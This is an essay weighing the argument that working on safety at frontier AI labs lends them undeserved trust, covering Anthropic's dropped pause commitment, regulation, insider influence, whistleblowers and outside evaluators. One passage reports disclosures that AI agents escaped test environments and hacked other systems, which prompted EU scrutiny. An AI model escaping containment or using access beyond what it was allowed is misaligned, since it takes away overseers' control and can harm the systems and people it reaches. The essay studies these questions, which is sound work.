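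Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so people who joined or defended it because they believed it would pause on its own were wrong to rely on that. Other parts of the policy worked better. Anthropic says that having to comply with level 3 pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also announced that it was dropping the pause commitment before a model triggered it, which Mowshowitz credits as more honest than breaking the promise quietly.

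Management made and withdrew the promise, so the episode is weaker evidence against the technical researchers than against the company. But the policy depended on the researchers' work. Anthropic was supposed to use tests for dangerous abilities to decide when to stop, and the results were not clear enough for that. This fits Ellen's view that safety research falls behind scaling while its existence reassures people.

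### Did the promises hold off regulation?

Mowshowitz writes that many people who feared AI had seen scaling policies as a compromise in which labs could carry on for now, provided they would stop if their safeguards fell behind. If he is right, the promise to stop made some people press less for limits, though he doesn't say how many, or whether any were legislators.

Experiments on environmental policy suggest that officials can react in the same way. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict government regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months, so participation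 was complete among the three labs Ellen names. People may not think about AI risk as they do about pollution, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with AI companies.

The laws passed since then seem to count against Ellen's argument, because safety commitments led to regulation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says that voluntary policies, including its own, helped to inform these rules. But a duty to publish a framework is much milder than a limit on scaling, and Ellen could answer that the labs' example helped legislators settle for the milder rule.

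Ó hÉigeartaigh makes roughly that charge. He says Anthropic used its commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to impose binding ones. Thomas replies that the aim was to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked, and that this failed partly because the politics changed. Deciding between them requires knowing what legislators would have done if the labs had promised nothing. Anthropic attributes slow government action to politicians coming to care more about competitiveness and growth, which could have happened without any safety-washing.

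### When safety work costs a lab its good name

If outsiders can't tell a strong safety team from a weak one, as Cotton-Barratt suspected, the case against taking an individual safety job at a lab is weaker. This argument applies less to a famous researcher or a trusted careers organisation, because outsiders recognise their names.

Safety staff can also find things that alarm people. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

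The Commission was asking about the kind of failure that the companies had disclosed, so the disclosures probably helped to prompt its questions. To act on them, it also needed the powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers, which it had held under the AI Act since August. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. It is unclear how much the labs' safety researchers had to do with the decision to disclose. Still, in this case news of dangerous behaviour led to regulatory scrutiny rather than the marketing benefit that Ellen expected.

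A reputation for safety can also hurt a lab. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. As another reason to distrust Anthropic, the organisers cited its dropped commitment to pause, which had helped it recruit people.

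This is good evidence that safety work does not guarantee a good reputation, at least among people who follow the labs closely. But the criticism came more than three years after the promise, and by then Anthropic had hired people who believed it and had built some of the most capable models in the world. Trust can cause the harm Ellen describes even if people later withdraw it.

### Taking the job without vouching for the lab

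Some people who work at the labs, or want to, have looked for ways to avoid lending them credibility. One way is to explain the decision publicly. When Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, he published a post about his intentions and his views on safety-focused people working at frontier companies. He wrote that he spoke only for himself and that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff beforehand. Such a post lets people in his field judge his reasons instead of guessing them from his job title, but customers and legislators are much less likely to read it.

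*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Mateusz Bagiński, 2025) calls on lab researchers who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so openly. If many did, outsiders could no longer assume that worried experts at a lab approve of its plans. That would reduce T, and the researchers could keep working on S.

One objection is that such statements could backfire. Karnofsky, explaining why Anthropic had not taken a harder line, wrote that the political will to slow AI down was missing and that "overreaching" could do harm. Researchers who call for a ban may also lose influence with colleagues, or lose their jobs. A commenter replied to Karnofsky that developers could help create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. That seems right, since few people are better placed to alarm legislators than the labs' own staff. But a lab that lets its employees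 campaign for a ban may look unusually open and principled, and gain some trust from that too.

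## Can safety staff change a lab from the inside?

Many people who take safety jobs at the labs hope to influence the company as well as do research. Ellen's sum can include that influence. If an employee's objection improves a decision, or a warning reaches the public in time, the benefit belongs in S even if the employee's research achieves nothing.

### The case for working inside

80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) says that a researcher at a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and more information than one outside. Someone who designs a lab's safety procedures can also talk to the people who will have to follow them. 80,000 Hours argues that some of these jobs reduce risk even if the company as a whole makes AI more dangerous. For example, protecting a powerful model from thieves is probably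 useful no matter how reckless its owner is.

The guide is more cautious about employees' influence. It says they can become part of a company's "conscience" by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning, but that in many cases this probably won't make a difference and could backfire. It treats influence as a bonus for people who have another good reason to work there.

A commenter in Ellen's LessWrong thread was more hopeful. He argued that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so a lab where some staff keep making a persuasive case for caution will end up more cautious than one where nobody does. He thought this justified taking even capabilities jobs. Colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher's worries about extinction as part of the job, but they may listen to a worried engineer. Engineers may also see projects that the company keeps from its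 safety team.

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He says he could reasonably work there even if the company did more harm than good, provided his own work did good, and he knows people who seem to do good at institutions he trusts much less. He also thinks a lab can help restrain AI development by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

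Carlsmith's argument answers people who say that nobody should work for a harmful company, but not Ellen, who objects to the effects of the safety researcher's own work. Carlsmith still has to show that what his work adds to safety outweighs the trust and commercial help it gives Anthropic.

Buck Shlegeris, of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that safety staff can help even at an irresponsible company. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a rushed, careless lab with ten employees who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. They have little political capital and must make themselves easier for the company to tolerate than to fire. He still thinks they could reduce the risk substantially.

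Commenters doubted that ten people would accomplish much. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter thought 0.3% more likely, though he agreed that they could do useful work with that much. He also expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and someone conceded in reply that some of them would need unusual hustle and political skill. Another commenter suggested that the company might stop hiring worried people because they cause trouble, or restrict its most advanced project to a small trusted group.

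Shlegeris returned to the subject in June 2026 in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, which considers a developer that cares much less about the risks than some of its staff do, but will make concessions to them up to a limit. If labs work like this, insiders can win precautions that place little burden on the company. Ellen wants them to win an end to scaling, which would be a much larger burden, and a company with a low limit would refuse.

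The argument from numbers also gets weaker as a lab hires more safety staff. Shlegeris said it didn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable precautions in place. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may be taking too much of the field's talent, and that he is adding to the problem. By Shlegeris's reasoning, a worried researcher should look first at the labs with the fewest worried people, but it may be hard to stay at those labs. Shlegeris says most people he has talked to who left AI companies over a lack of caution left mainly because they found working there very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere.

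### What the job does to people

Ellen expects competition to move safety staff into product work and weaken their judgement before they can change the company. He shared an unconfirmed report that DeepMind safety staff were working on Gemini. He heard it from one person, who had heard it from someone connected to people at DeepMind, and he asked readers with contacts there to check. Nobody seems to have confirmed it publicly since.

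There is little later evidence. Google DeepMind's main safety team said in July 2026 that it was focusing more on getting its methods into production, but putting safety methods into a product is different from abandoning safety work for product work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies inviting people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles instead. That is closer to what Ellen fears, though it happens before the applicants are hired.

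The career guide agrees with much of what Ellen says about judgement. It says managers are mostly honest about the good their company does, but warns that companies select people who believe in it. Because of the pay, some employees stay longer than they think they should. The guide advises people to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave, and keep asking themselves whether they would.

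Carlsmith has taken similar precautions. He intends to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He declined to promise that his views wouldn't move towards his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to mistrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, since colleagues can be right, but someone whose judgement the job had distorted would probably be just as confident.

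Joe Rogero is more sceptical than Ellen about influence from inside a lab. In his 2025 essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, he says he struggles even to state a strong case for it. He thinks nobody who enters the field now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from within a lab. Staff who care about safety have limited professional standing and must use it carefully to keep their jobs. Rogero accepts that Anthropic is trying to align its models, but he thinks that if its alignment researchers advised against training the next one, the company could not follow their advice for long without losing its investors.

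A commenter accused Rogero of "selectively applied fatalism" about the labs, arguing that groups are made up of people whose beliefs affect what the group does. The charge has some force, because Rogero also calls it foolish to dismiss a worldwide halt as unachievable. He has reasons for treating governments differently: many policymakers are worried in private, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis can change policy quickly. But a crisis could also change a lab quickly, and it would then matter who worked there.

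Another reader asked Rogero how anyone would align AI if the leading labs had no alignment researchers. He replied that ordinary engineers could probably apply a complete set of instructions written by outsiders. That may be true, but nobody has written such instructions. Until somebody does, a lab needs people who can judge which published methods work on its own models.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

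The LessWrong commenter who defended capabilities jobs relied partly on replaceability, since he expected a less worried person to take any post you refused.

Some invented numbers show how much this argument needs. Suppose again that a safety researcher brings 1 unit of safety and 7 of harm, for a net effect of −6. A less concerned replacement brings only half a unit of safety and the same harms, for a net effect of −6.5. If the lab is certain to fill the post, the first researcher improves matters by half a unit by taking it, even though the work is harmful. If the lab would fill it only with probability p, refusing has an expected effect of −6.5p, and taking the job is better only if:

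6.5p > 6, so p > 0.92

80,000 Hours gives reasons to doubt that p is so high and that the replacement would do as much harm. Labs pay well and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talent and that one more candidate means more work gets done. An offer is also evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate. In the example, if the replacement did half a unit less harm through capabilities, your advantage would disappear even at p = 1. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality gives you a reason not to do harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it. It makes these points about harmful jobs but thinks many safety jobs are beneficial, in which case being better than your replacement is a reason to accept.

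Ellen's main answer is that the choice is collective as well as individual. One refusal leaves p almost unchanged, but a lab that loses hundreds of candidates will have more trouble filling its posts. A public refusal would also reduce T for everyone still working there. The drawback is that the labs would employ fewer people who care about safety. A commenter on Ellen's 2025 history of Anthropic's founders argued that this would be the main effect of a boycott of capabilities work, and that any slowdown would be small by comparison. Whether collective refusal would help depends on how many people would refuse, which nobody knows, and on what they would do instead. Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators offer many more safety jobs than they used to.

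Companies reason about replaceability too. In the first version of its career guide, published in June 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested that moving faster might keep out projects less cautious than the existing ones. Ellen replied that staff at all three competing labs were probably telling themselves something similar. On 2 March 2026, soon after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, he asked on LessWrong, "If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?" If every lab answers no, each can correctly say that stopping alone would achieve little.

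### What happened when insiders spoke out

Ellen's own test is whether employees expose bad engineering practice. Rogero has three doubts about joining a lab to do this. Labs are likely to restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a newcomer will see less than people who already plan to speak up. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because even a company that cannot fire them can keep them away from sensitive work. There may also never be a single piece of evidence that outsiders recognise as alarming, so the whistleblower may be tempted to wait too long.

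OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of safety staff losing an argument inside a lab. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Saleem reported in *A Key OpenAI Executive Quits* that Leike complained of struggling to get computing power and of the company's attention to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. He had told the public something important about OpenAI's priorities, but the company didn't restore the team or its computing power.

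Former employees had more success changing OpenAI's exit contracts, which barred them from criticising the company or even saying that the contracts existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose his shares. The terms later became public, and OpenAI dropped them after an outcry. Former employees then had less to lose by criticising the company. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project and co-write the forecast AI 2027.

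In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff go public if the other channels failed. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October, but it is hard to know how much the letter influenced the policy.

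Suchir Balaji came closest to making the kind of disclosure Ellen had asked for. He had spent nearly four years at OpenAI and helped gather its training data. In October 2024, after leaving, he told the *New York Times* that the company had broken copyright law, and he published an analysis arguing that its use of the data was not fair use. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, and in November its lawyers named him as someone likely to hold relevant documents. He died later that month, aged 26. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. No court seems to have relied on his statements.

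Ellen predicted that evidence about training data would help lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, so he was right that such evidence can be expensive for a lab. But the authors reached that settlement without a public whistleblower, and Anthropic kept scaling.

Other insiders have set conditions for leaving. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 told Ellen in 2025 that he would have quit and spoken out years earlier if he had agreed with Ellen's view of the company. He had already written down some conditions. He would leave if he came to think Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity, or if it seriously or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy or misled the public about it. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, readers asked him whether this was a violation. He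 said it wasn't, because changing a policy is different from violating it, and he thought the new version was better. He said that knowingly misleading content in a risk report, for example, would count. Writing conditions in advance makes it harder to rationalise staying, but he alone judged whether they had been met, partly using information that outsiders couldn't see.

80,000 Hours reports that people who stayed had some influence. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and that OpenAI responded with meaningful clarifications and commitments. The page doesn't list these clarifications or commitments, so their value is hard to judge.

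Two of the people who left Anthropic in 2026 drew attention to risk without exposing a particular practice. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned to study poetry. *The person keeping Claude safe just quit and chose poetry instead* (Banc, 2026) says he was concerned that wisdom was lagging behind capability. Later that year the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

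In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a reply to Coxon's resignation from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Hubinger said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried than junior ones.

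Hubinger's statement is evidence against part of Ellen's third reason. He has worked at a lab for years, and neither his colleagues nor his pay has persuaded him that the danger is small. He also told the public not to assume that Anthropic has solved the problem, which is what a researcher who wants to reduce T should do. Newport responded by suggesting that Congress act. But there is no sign that Anthropic slowed down, and Hubinger kept his job there. In 2024 Ellen had asked when people who discuss extinction with their colleagues would start to resist scaling: "If not now, when?" Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows that a lab's senior safety staff can agree with its critics about the danger and carry on working.

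By Ellen's standard, the record is mixed. Insiders spoke out and got OpenAI to change its contracts. But most of them warned about future catastrophe or their employer's priorities, whereas Ellen had asked for evidence of harms already happening. Balaji supplied that kind of evidence, but he had worked on data and models rather than safety. None of these disclosures led a lab to stop scaling.

### Legal protection and outside evaluators

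The law now protects some employees who raise safety concerns. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

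SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This gives safety staff an advantage over the worried engineers whom the LessWrong commenter thought better placed to speak, although older California laws protect any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. The Act doesn't give anyone the right to take confidential information to the press, which the 2024 letter had called for as a last resort. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of what Ellen wants exposed, such as the underpayment of data workers or pollution from AI hardware, falls outside that definition.

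Some outsiders can now see inside a lab without working for it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. The company can insist on narrow redactions but cannot block their reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

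These arrangements offer some of the benefits that Shiller expected from safety staff, because the evaluators can track what a lab is doing and record their concerns. A lab manager cannot reassign them to a product team, and their careers depend less on the lab's success. However, they don't replace employees who build safeguards, and a lab can advertise their presence as a sign of good conduct. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does. METR has no such power, so its reports will restrain Anthropic only if the company, its customers or a government acts on them.
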